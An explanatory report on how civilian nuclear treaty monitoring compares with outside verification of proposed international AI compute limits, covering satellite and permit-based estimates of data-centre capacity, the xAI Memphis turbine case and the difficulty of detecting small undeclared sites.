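# What civilian nuclear monitoring suggests for public verification of AI agreements

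## Citizens as treaty monitors, and the AI limits they might check

Civilian nuclear monitoring is the tracking of nuclear weapons and facilities by people and organisations outside government. They use open-source analysis, which means drawing conclusions from information that anyone may lawfully obtain or buy, such as satellite images, trade records, earthquake readings and company filings. The practice took shape in the 1980s. It has recently attracted new interest because a number of researchers want governments to agree limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI). As in arms control, each side would need a way to know whether the others were keeping to the agreement.

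Governments mostly check for themselves whether other states comply with a treaty. They send inspectors and use national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools for monitoring another state without its help. Societal verification is the monitoring that citizens, scientists and civil society groups do alongside governments.

### From Szilard to Rotblat

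*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (Al-Sayed, Glaser and Mian, 2023) traces the idea of citizens monitoring treaties to a 1946 essay in which the physicist Leo Szilard asked whether an inspection system could avert an arms race. Szilard had scientists in mind more than the general public. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2007), introducing the book that carried the essay, described the monitors as a "supranational cadre of scientists" and thought the suggestion naive in light of Iran and North Korea.

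In the late 1950s, Seymour Melman, an engineering professor at Columbia University, and the arms control analyst Lewis Bohn independently proposed that ordinary people report violations, by their neighbours or their own government, to an international authority. They called this "inspection by the people". Melman argued that a government needs a great many people to hide a stockpile, and that a leak from any one of them would be enough to spoil the plan (Bansak, 2012). According to Portnoy's *Arms Control Procedure* (1971), the scheme would need enough people who were willing to report, had a safe channel for doing so, and had a fair chance of learning about a violation and recognising it as one. The authority would also need to be able to tell true reports from false ones.

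By the time Portnoy wrote, politicians and academics had almost entirely dropped the subject. The United States worried about spying, and the big powers had acquired surveillance aircraft and then satellites, which seemed to make monitoring by the public unnecessary.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the wartime bomb project and later co-founded the Pugwash movement of scientists for disarmament, revived the idea after the Cold War. The term "societal verification" comes from his 1992 article, a modified version of a book chapter that appeared the following year. The chapter, *Societal Verification* (Rotblat, 1993), considers the hardest case, a treaty that abolishes nuclear weapons. For other weapons, Rotblat wrote, people generally accept checks that are 90 to 95 per cent effective. In a world without nuclear weapons, he argued, even a few hidden bombs would give their owner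 the power of blackmail, so the error has to be very close to zero. He did not believe that inspections and satellites alone could achieve this. Iraq was a recent example. Its undeclared nuclear work had gone on for years, mostly outside what international inspectors routinely looked at.

Al-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two models in Rotblat's plan. In the first, insiders who work in the relevant laboratories, plants and industries tell the international authority when they notice unexplained purchases, odd recruitment or a colleague who has stopped publishing. In the second, outsiders with no part in the programme may see a building go up, material being moved, or changes in the land and water around a site.

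Rotblat defined his term as monitoring by any means other than technological verification, and he counted aerial reconnaissance as technological. Read strictly, his definition excludes the study of satellite pictures, which is now the most visible work outside groups do. Later definitions are broader and include it.

### The practice that grew up

Today's groups owe less to Rotblat than to researchers who wanted to argue with their own governments. In the 1980s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, began publishing the *Nuclear Weapons Databook*, a series that used open sources to catalogue the nuclear weapons of the United States, the Soviet Union and others. In the early 1990s American and Russian sellers began selling spy-satellite images, and John Pike's Public Eye programme at the Federation of American Scientists used such images to inform public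 debate about arsenals around the world. Unfounded American and British allegations about Iraqi weapons in the early 2000s gave analysts another reason to do their own research.

Rotblat wanted citizens in every country to watch their own state, under a treaty that made reporting both a right and a duty. Today, a small number of organisations in a handful of mostly Western countries study other countries' programmes instead, often those that Washington and its allies already distrust. They publish in the media rather than reporting to an international authority, and no treaty gives them a role. The states that negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017 did not adopt a proposed "Rotblat clause", which would have written societal verification and protection for citizens into the text.

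Some specialists have since given ordinary citizens a smaller role. Bryan Lee's *Revisiting The Promise of Societal Verification in the Age of Social Media*, published in WMD Junction, proposes replacing inspection by the people with help from "select people", meaning experts. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, convened a group whose 2014 report, *Redefining Societal Verification*, defines societal verification as states or international organisations checking a treaty with information produced by individuals and expert communities. The group did not want governments to task citizens with whistleblowing.

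NTI also distinguishes monitoring from verification. Monitoring is the technical work of gathering evidence of what a party does, and it rarely yields certainty. Verification means deciding what the treaty requires and whether the evidence shows that the party has complied. NTI calls this a political process and leaves it to states. For example, a private group that photographs new cooling towers behind a warehouse is monitoring, but concluding that the warehouse breaks a treaty is verification, which depends as much on the treaty's wording as on the photograph. By this standard, most "public verification" is public monitoring, which a government may or may not act on.

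### Fissile material and compute

Nuclear monitoring can focus on fissile material, because every nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains less than one per cent of the isotope that a uranium bomb needs, so a state must raise that share, usually with long rows of centrifuges. To get plutonium, a state must run a reactor and then chemically separate the plutonium from the spent fuel. Both routes require unusual plants and equipment that outsiders can look for.

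In AI, the usual candidate for the same role is compute, which means either the capacity of AI chips or the total calculation done with them. An AI model is a very large set of numbers. In training, the developer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. Inference is running the trained model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Training and inference both consist mainly of huge numbers of multiplications and additions, and both run on AI chips, which are processors that do many of these operations at once.

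A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of these operations. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures speed. Analysts often count hardware in H100-equivalents, after a chip from the American company Nvidia. One H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at a precision common in training. If each chip reaches 40 per cent of that speed in practice, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes a thousand H100s about a month. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take a million H100s the same time.

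AI chips resemble fissile material in how they are supplied. Large-scale training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that are hard to make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies are involved in making them: TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A regime that monitors these firms could track new chips from the factory onwards, much as nuclear safeguards track uranium.

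The nuclear comparison is weaker for monitoring how AI chips are used. The same chips serve permitted and forbidden purposes, so a cluster can train a prohibited model one week and serve customers the next. Plutonium emits radiation that a detector can pick up, whereas a chip gives off heat, like any other electrical equipment. Physics also keeps the amount of material needed for a bomb fairly constant, while better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given AI ability. On the political side, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which treats arms control as a case study for AI treaties, warned that states would probably accept less cost to verify agreements on AI, which then ranked low among their security concerns, than to verify nuclear ones.

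### What the proposed limits would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal, and it combines several kinds of limit. It contains a draft treaty for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that AI far beyond human ability could cause human extinction.

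Their draft treaty forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. By the estimates they cite, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the treaty would forbid training runs of a size that two companies had already completed by 2025.

It also bars anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the rough arithmetic above, they would need five years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about 18 days to pass 10²², where monitoring is supposed to start. The chip limit therefore helps enforce the ban much more than the duty to seek approval. Other versions of a chip cap limit processing speed or the number of new chips that factories may produce.

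Reporting duties are less drastic and more common. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven included a registry of chip locations and five included reporting of compute use. Scher and colleagues would also ban certain research, because a cap on training does not stop people from finding better algorithms. The ban would cover work that leads towards superintelligence and work that would undermine the treaty's verification. They would enforce it partly through interviews and whistleblowers, which applies Rotblat's insider model to the kind of limit that outsiders can observe least.

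A compute threshold is the amount of compute above which a rule requires reporting or monitoring of an activity, or forbids it. Four of the eight proposals specify one: the treaty draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The figures come from Koopmanschap and Barten's table.

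| Proposal | Training forbidden above (FLOP) | Speed forbidden above (FLOP/s) | Training needs a licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Hardware needs a licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ (10²³ for further training of an existing model) | – | 10²² | 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
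| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

The lowest and highest bans on training differ by a factor of a thousand, which greatly changes the monitor's job. Aguirre's speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 100 megawatts, and people can find a facility of that size. Sixteen H100s, however, fit into two servers in an office cupboard. An answer about whether outsiders could check one limit in the table may therefore not apply to the next.

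### No binding limit so far

As of early December 2026, no treaty or other binding agreement between states caps AI training, limits chips, requires states to report their compute or bans AI research. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and contains no such cap.

The United States and China have got as far as talking. At their September summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026) and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November the two governments reached an understanding that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither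 has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026), and it is hard to see what an outsider could check. According to a November headline in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, five years of AI safety talks brought no progress (*Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса*, 2026).

Advocates are still asking for the first AI rule. In September, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, called for a prohibition, and Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, urged international lawyers to start work. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier AI development in ways that others can verify and independently audit.

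Whether they are right depends on the rule and the evidence. A seismologist who records the shock of an underground nuclear explosion has evidence of something very close to the act a test ban forbids. Nobody outside a data centre can count the FLOP in a training run, so an outsider has to infer whether it exceeds a treaty's limit from cooling equipment, customs records or company announcements. For each nuclear method proposed for AI, it is therefore worth asking who observes what, and what the observation proves.

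## What a known AI data centre shows from outside

A signature is an observable trace, such as heat, cooling equipment or a seismic wave, that points to a particular activity. Nearly all the signatures of a large AI data centre come from its use of electricity. The operator has to bring in tens or hundreds of megawatts (MW) and remove about as much heat, because chips turn almost all the power they draw into heat. Most of the equipment for both jobs stands outdoors. Analysts who already know where a site is can photograph that equipment, count it and estimate the computing power inside.

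Much of the public work comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute. Its database of large sites started with 13 American data centres, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and now covers 99.

### Reading a site from above

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation distinguishes a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (Krawec, 2026) gives a fuller guide to recognising these and other features in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. The table draws on both sources.

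| Feature | Appearance from above | What it suggests | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling towers | Rectangular blocks with a row of large round fans | How much heat the site can remove | Other cooling equipment can look similar |
| Air-cooled chillers | Box-like units with many small fans | How much heat the site can remove | The fans show up clearly only at about 30 centimetres per pixel or finer |
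| Backup generators | Thin rectangles in even rows beside the hall, without fans | Roughly the site's peak power | Some of the largest sites have far less backup than peak power |
| Substation | Grey lot with transformers, steel frames and cables | Supply from the grid | In China and the Gulf it often stands inside a building, and it may serve the neighbours |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | Power generated on site | The power plant may be miles away |

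An analyst can sometimes estimate a substation's capacity from its size alone. At Colossus, the data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee, the local utility had labelled one planned substation as 150 MW in a published image. Krawec saw another of about the same size and inferred that its capacity was also 150 MW, which matched the utility's announcement. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data centre projects, judged from satellite images in 2026 that the second substation was complete.

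Repeated images also show when each stage of construction happened. Krawec lists the stages in order: land clearing, hall layout, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, cooling and substations, and commissioning. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at ten metres per pixel, are detailed enough to show the early stages. While the foundations are exposed, an analyst may be able to count the planned rows of computer racks.

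Commissioning is harder to date because it happens indoors. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* tracks a campus of eight buildings in Texas, where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in March 2026, though fewer cars were parked outside them than outside Buildings 1 and 2. On 22 April Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, about what the first two buildings draw. Epoch AI settled on late May as its estimate for Buildings 3 and 4. Oracle's post had moved that estimate by weeks, after the images stopped being informative.

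Small visible details help a little in judging whether a data centre is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* treats coloured smears on the cooling fans and cars parked at the entrances, taken together, as strong evidence that two buildings at a Meta site in Utah are running. The smears appear when fan blades are turning, because the satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment.

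Nuclear sites offer much of the same evidence. The Federation of American Scientists has labelled the parts of China's CFR-600 reactor on satellite images in a similar way, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has its own team of image analysts. But some signs come only from nuclear work. A reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, needs heavy shielding and releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect downwind. Everything in the table above is ordinary industrial equipment, and only the combination and quantity suggest AI.

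### Heat and paperwork

An ordinary photograph shows what the operator has installed, and a thermal image can show whether it is running. SatVu (2025), a London company, released a thermal image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, at a resolution of 3.5 metres, in which the cooling systems and substations stand out because of their heat. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, SatVu promises investors proof that a site has started up, often days or weeks before the operator announces it.

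That is a sales pitch, and the public evidence for it is thin so far. The Rockdale site is a bitcoin mine. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reported that the picture was old and came from a satellite whose camera had since failed. The replacement satellite launched on 30 March 2026, and Krawec suggests thermal images of working data centres as a subject for further research. Thermal cameras on drones and aircraft have already produced useful results, as the xAI case below shows.

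Air-quality permits often contain details that images cannot show. Data centres in the United States normally need these permits because their diesel generators and gas turbines pollute the air, and the applications may include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the rating of each engine. For example, a draft permit from the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment would let one data centre add 44 emergency generators and 16 cooling towers, and burn up to 1,180,000 gallons of diesel a year. At Abilene, Cleanview found the turbine models and their combined capacity of 360 MW in permit documents, then used satellite images to work out that construction took 13 months.

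But permits describe plans, which can change. Many local governments do not put permits online, and rules differ from country to country. A government that wanted to break an AI treaty could decline to publish its permits.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI can seldom find a site's compute directly, so it uses a six-step method to estimate it. Its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that cooling is a useful clue to power, which can then be related to compute and cost.

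1. Identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure or count their fans.
2. Estimate how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, using the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of the unit.
3. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead". The result is IT power, meaning the power available to the computing equipment. The division is necessary because lighting and power supplies give off heat too.
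4. Infer the type of chip. Unless someone has disclosed it, Epoch AI looks at which chips the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened.
5. Divide the IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the server and the network. For chips from makers other than Nvidia, Epoch AI takes the chip's rated power and multiplies it by 1.74.
6. Multiply the number of chips by the speed of each at 8-bit precision, a coarse number format common in training. Divide by the speed of an H100 in that format, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, to get H100-equivalents.

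For one building at Abilene, 103 MW of IT power corresponds to about 50,000 Nvidia GB200-generation chips. Each chip counts as roughly two and a half H100s, which gives about 127,000 H100-equivalents. To estimate the whole facility's power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

An estimate of a unit's cooling capacity based on its specifications alone can be half or double the true value, depending on how the operator runs the unit. Epoch AI has done better in practice. Where it had another figure for comparison, its model's predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. This range somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the reference data. Epoch AI claims more broadly that about 80 per cent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the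 true value.

If a treaty capped a site's power, errors of this size would leave a sizeable range of estimates inconclusive. If overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, an estimate would have to be 40 per cent above the cap before an analyst could be about 90 per cent sure of a breach.

The method also fails if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI once mistook a Microsoft site's condensers for cooling towers and estimated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Its cooling model currently does not cover Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

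### Omaha and Abilene

Epoch AI illustrates the cooling model with a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. An aerial image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and Epoch AI reports that the model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW. It then compares this with the water flow in a permit document, 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat:

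144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than one per cent, but they describe different things. In the draft permit from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (2025), 144,480 gallons is the total for 14 towers in two buildings. Seven towers would account for half of that, which corresponds to about 106 MW.

Either the model overestimated this building's cooling by a factor of two, or the 210.5 MW covers both buildings and Epoch AI's description mentions only one. The second explanation seems more likely, because Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building at 79 MW of IT power, which is plausible with 106 MW of cooling but makes little sense with 210.5 MW. The discrepancy therefore probably doesn't discredit the model, but the published example does not demonstrate what it appears to. Anyone can discover this because the method and the permit are both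 public.

Omaha also shows how much the estimate of computing capacity depends on step four, the type of chip. Epoch AI puts each of the first three buildings at 79 MW. But because it assumes newer chips in the later buildings, it estimates 40,000 H100-equivalents in the first, 48,000 in the second and 111,000 in the third, which it thinks opened in mid-2026. It projects about 400,000 for a fifth building, expected in 2028.

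Under Aguirre's proposed speed limit of about 100,000 H100s, the first two buildings would narrowly comply, with a combined total of 88,000. If Google refitted both with the chips that Epoch AI assumes for the third, they would reach 222,000, but the fans, generators and substation could look the same as before.

A reactor's output is easier to estimate from its heat than a data centre's is. A reactor that burns natural uranium makes roughly a gram of plutonium for every megawatt of heat it sustains for a day, and that ratio stays about the same over decades. But the compute a data centre gets from a megawatt rises with each generation of chips.

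Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building at Abilene, some from reported capacities and others from its cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy. In September 2026, Oracle's Clay Magouyrk told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with a combined 618 MW. That is 103 MW of IT power per building, the same figure Epoch AI uses.

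The match is a weaker test than it looks, because Crusoe, the site's developer, had already reported 103 MW per building, so the match is only between two companies' figures. The six estimates are stronger evidence for the outside view, because they came from different kinds of source and the highest was still only 37 per cent above the lowest.

### Counting turbines in Memphis

At Colossus, outsiders used aerial images to check whether xAI was meeting a legal requirement. The company began operating the site in June 2024 and powered it partly with gas turbines that had no air permit. The county health department held that temporary turbines did not need one, The Daily Memphian reported in *Permits not required for temporary xAI turbines*. Officials cited an exemption of up to 364 days. Patrick Anderson of the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, replied that no such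 exemption existed for turbines and that the 364 days had passed anyway, according to Fortune (2025).

By then the Southern Environmental Law Center had obtained aerial images with help from SouthWings, an organisation that arranges flights for conservation groups. The images showed 35 turbines, more than xAI had included in its permit application. The Center's *New images reveal Elon Musk's xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025) put the turbines' combined capacity at 422 MW, about the same as a nearby public gas plant.

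Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, claimed in mid-April that only 15 turbines were in use, according to the website 512 Pixels. Thermal images that the Center released in April showed more than 30 operating, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. A photograph of 35 turbines would not have been enough to refute the mayor's claim, since some might have been idle.

In June the Center, on behalf of the civil rights organisation NAACP, gave xAI formal notice of a lawsuit. In July the county granted a permit for 15 turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025) criticised the decision because xAI was still using other turbines that the permit did not cover. *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* (Belanger, 2025) reported that images showed 24 turbines on the site then. The NAACP (2025) and a local group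 appealed against the permit two weeks later.

By 19 October 2025, Krawec could count only 12 turbines and concluded that xAI was now keeping to its limit. Krawec dates permission for 15 temporary turbines to 2024, whereas the Center and Floodlight describe the turbines as unpermitted until July 2025.

The October count covers only the Memphis site. The NAACP later alleged in a lawsuit that, between August and December 2025, xAI was installing turbines without permits a few miles away in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second data centre, Colossus 2. Floodlight flew a thermal drone over Southaven in late January 2026 and found 15 unpermitted turbines running. Less than two weeks earlier, the federal Environmental Protection Agency had restated that such turbines need permits. Mississippi's regulator did not dispute that the turbines were running, but said state law classed them as portable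 or mobile units and temporarily exempted them.

The NAACP sued in April 2026 over at least 27 turbines with a capacity of at least 495 MW. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that the court rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case on 19 October. On 30 October, federal judge Debra Brown ruled that the turbines were not exempt as mobile sources and refused to dismiss the case, which continues.

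Outsiders established the facts quickly, but more than a year later the parties were still arguing about what the rule meant. A treaty monitor might struggle to establish even the facts. Private groups can charter a plane over Memphis and sue under the Clean Air Act, but few other countries with large data centres allow both. The facts were also easier to establish because the dispute concerned turbines, which people can count in photographs.

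### What stays inside the building

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on AI compute, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to Krawec, they thought it was difficult to determine the number of chips, the type of chip and the power consumption from images. Krawec concedes that satellites cannot see chips, but argues that the images provide an independent check on construction and visible equipment, and a basis for broad estimates of capacity.

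The two positions are closer than they sound and differ mainly over power capacity. Krawec, who contributed to Epoch AI's database, points out that its estimates for Colossus, roughly 200 to 500 MW, are consistent with the published figure of 300 MW. That range is too wide to settle many treaty disputes. Still, Epoch AI's overall record suggests that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about estimating power capacity, at least where permits and company figures supplement the pictures.

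They still seem to be right about chips. Epoch AI identifies chip types mostly from ownership data and disclosures, and its chip counts depend on those types. Fans also show a hall's capacity rather than its consumption. They indicate how much heat the hall could shed if it were full of working chips, but the operator may have filled only half of it.

The workload is harder to determine from outside, because a hall needs power and cooling whether it is training a model or serving customers. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, a single Abilene building could complete 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount Scher and colleagues would forbid, in less than six hours. Epoch AI's page on Abilene has five high-resolution images.

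Outsiders often can't even be sure who uses a data centre. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as the user at Omaha but marks this as "speculative", and the public notice from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy lists Westwood Solutions LLC as the permit holder. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from cloud companies, often under secret arrangements. If a treaty licensed developers, an outsider could measure a data hall accurately and still not know which developer's licence to check.

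## Finding an unannounced site and telling what it is used for

The owners of the sites in Abilene, Omaha and Memphis applied for permits and made announcements, so analysts already knew where to look. Monitoring a treaty would also mean searching for undeclared sites, which are facilities that a party has not reported even though an agreement requires it to. After finding one, someone would still have to establish what the chips inside were doing.

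Skill at describing a known site does not carry over to finding an unannounced one or telling what it is used for. Epoch AI first learns of sites from news, satellite images and its earlier research, and only then measures them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) cites a senior American official who argued in 1967, before governments had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), that governments could often locate nuclear facilities by their own means but usually could not tell what went on in them without inspection.

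### Who found the hidden nuclear sites

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets five states keep nuclear weapons and bars its other members from having them. Each of those other members must accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it declares its nuclear facilities and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the nuclear material there.

Iraq had accepted such an agreement. Through the 1980s inspectors visited its declared facilities while the government worked towards a bomb in other buildings. The full programme became known only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors powers far beyond their normal ones. People outside government contributed little to the discovery. They could not yet buy detailed satellite images, and the public learned about the main enrichment sites from the inspectors' findings.

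Outsiders did more in the case of Natanz, in Iran. The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an opposition group in exile, made the site public in August 2002 and described it as a plant for making nuclear fuel. In December the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, published commercial satellite images and correctly argued that Iran was building a centrifuge plant to enrich uranium. But outsiders may not have been the first to know. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds a compelling case that American intelligence had already tipped off the IAEA.

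Intelligence agencies had found Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates, but the public did not know about it until Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007. In October the same Washington institute located the bombed site on commercial images. A commercial satellite had photographed the building as early as 2003, but outside analysts had no reason to look there. According to Baker, Western agencies notified the IAEA only after the bombing, and the IAEA took several more years to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

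Baker counts four states in which the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities: Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. The investigations in Iran, Syria and North Korea began mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies, while the IAEA's post-war powers were decisive in Iraq. The IAEA's ordinary procedures did not lead it to the hidden site in any of the four, although its first inspections in North Korea showed that the state had processed more plutonium than it admitted.

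The inspection system failed to find secret facilities mainly because its designers had built it to check material at declared ones. It has done that job well, and no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility covered by a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead. According to experts whom Baker cites, the negotiators had expected national intelligence agencies to detect such plants and report them. The IAEA could in theory demand a special inspection of a suspect location, but in practice it first needed credible evidence of a violation. It did not carry out a special inspection even after the bombing in Syria.

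The near miss in Iraq persuaded governments to draft the Additional Protocol, a supplement to states' safeguards agreements that many states have since accepted. It requires states to report more of their nuclear-related sites and gives inspectors much wider access to suspect places. Baker knows of no major failure under this stronger system but calls it nearly untested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued weapons while applying it. The system is also slow. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both agreements in force had undeclared nuclear materials or activities.

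The IAEA had about $150 million for verification in 2022, yet Baker judges that it still has no comprehensive process of its own for finding undeclared facilities. A research institute with a satellite subscription would probably not do better. Commercial images have been more useful for checking what a government says about a site already under suspicion. For example, Iran told the IAEA that there had been no activity at one location during a certain period, but commercially available images contradicted this.

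### How detection fails as sites get smaller

The owners of the largest AI data centres mostly want publicity, so their sites are far easier to find than the nuclear sites in Iraq or Syria were. But the public map still has large gaps. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites will be too obscure to appear in news, rumours or existing databases, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of compute. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing about 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A determined search could find more, since Epoch AI was looking only for large sites.

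Koopmanschap and Barten have made the most systematic attempt to identify where detection fails. The table combines their assessment of sites that nobody is trying to hide with the time each site would need to reach the limits set by two of the proposed training bans, at the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling | How well it stands out | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
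|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Clearly | 7 hours | 9.5 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly detectable | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Poorly | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Not at all | 9.5 months | 790 years |

Unannounced sites become easier to spot at around 10 MW, because cooling towers and similar equipment make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to attract attention. A 1 MW site, by contrast, uses the same kind of chiller as a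 hospital, hotel or supermarket. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre container and uses a type of air-conditioning unit found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a test of these limits in Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), which picks out data centres from satellite images. The classifier found every site above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. A classifier that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen, so the result is weak evidence that small sites are undetectable. The test also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so it doesn't show where performance begins to drop.

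The classifier's accuracy above 10 MW is also uncertain, because Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many larger sites it recognised or how often it mistook other buildings for data centres. The rate of such mistakes would matter a great deal in a nationwide search, where hidden sites are rare and false alarms can easily outnumber them. Some large sites also lack recognisable cooling equipment, as Amazon's standard design shows.

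The number of candidate sites grows quickly as the size threshold falls. In *Compute at Scale* (2023), Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, with 70 per cent confidence, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. They thought the count of large ones was probably too low, because they lacked data on Chinese facilities and on data centres that companies run for themselves. The number above 1 MW must lie between these two estimates. A small team could examine a thousand sites one by one, but probably not thirty thousand.

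Electricity records would narrow the search only a little. Data centres draw a high, steady load, but so do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Outsiders also rarely see a utility's customer records. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, but they need access to the airspace.

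With the 10 MW detection limit, outside monitoring could contribute a good deal to enforcing the ban at 10²⁷ FLOP that Miotti and Aguirre propose, because a site small enough to escape notice would need at least eight years to break it. Monitoring could contribute very little to enforcing the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, since a 1 MW site could break it in a month.

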